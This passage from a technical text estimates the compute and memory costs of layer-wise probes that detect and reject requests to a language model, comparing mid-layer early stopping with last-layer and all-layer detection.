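of the total time spent reading requests. At layer 16 of 32, with one request in ten rejected, that is 5%, or about 0.5 milliseconds per request on average. The probe itself takes 0.2 of those milliseconds.

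Stopping at a middle layer saves little computation compared with what any detector saves by preventing a reply. A 200-token reply takes roughly 200 further passes through the model. If each pass took about as long as reading the request, a last-layer detector would save 200 passes and a detector halfway up would save 200.5. Stopping early matters more when the request is long and the reply is short, such as when a customer pastes in a whole contract and asks a yes-or-no question. A server that processes requests in batches would also need software that can drop one partway through.

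Combining all the layers gives up this saving, because the detector can't finish before the last layer has run. The scoring need not add much time. In Meza De la Jara and colleagues' measurements on CLIP, using all layers took about 3% to 9% longer than using the last one, which was far less than the variation between runs. Memory can be a bigger problem. With 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrices for all 32 layers would take about 2.1 gigabytes, while a logistic probe at every layer would need about half a megabyte.
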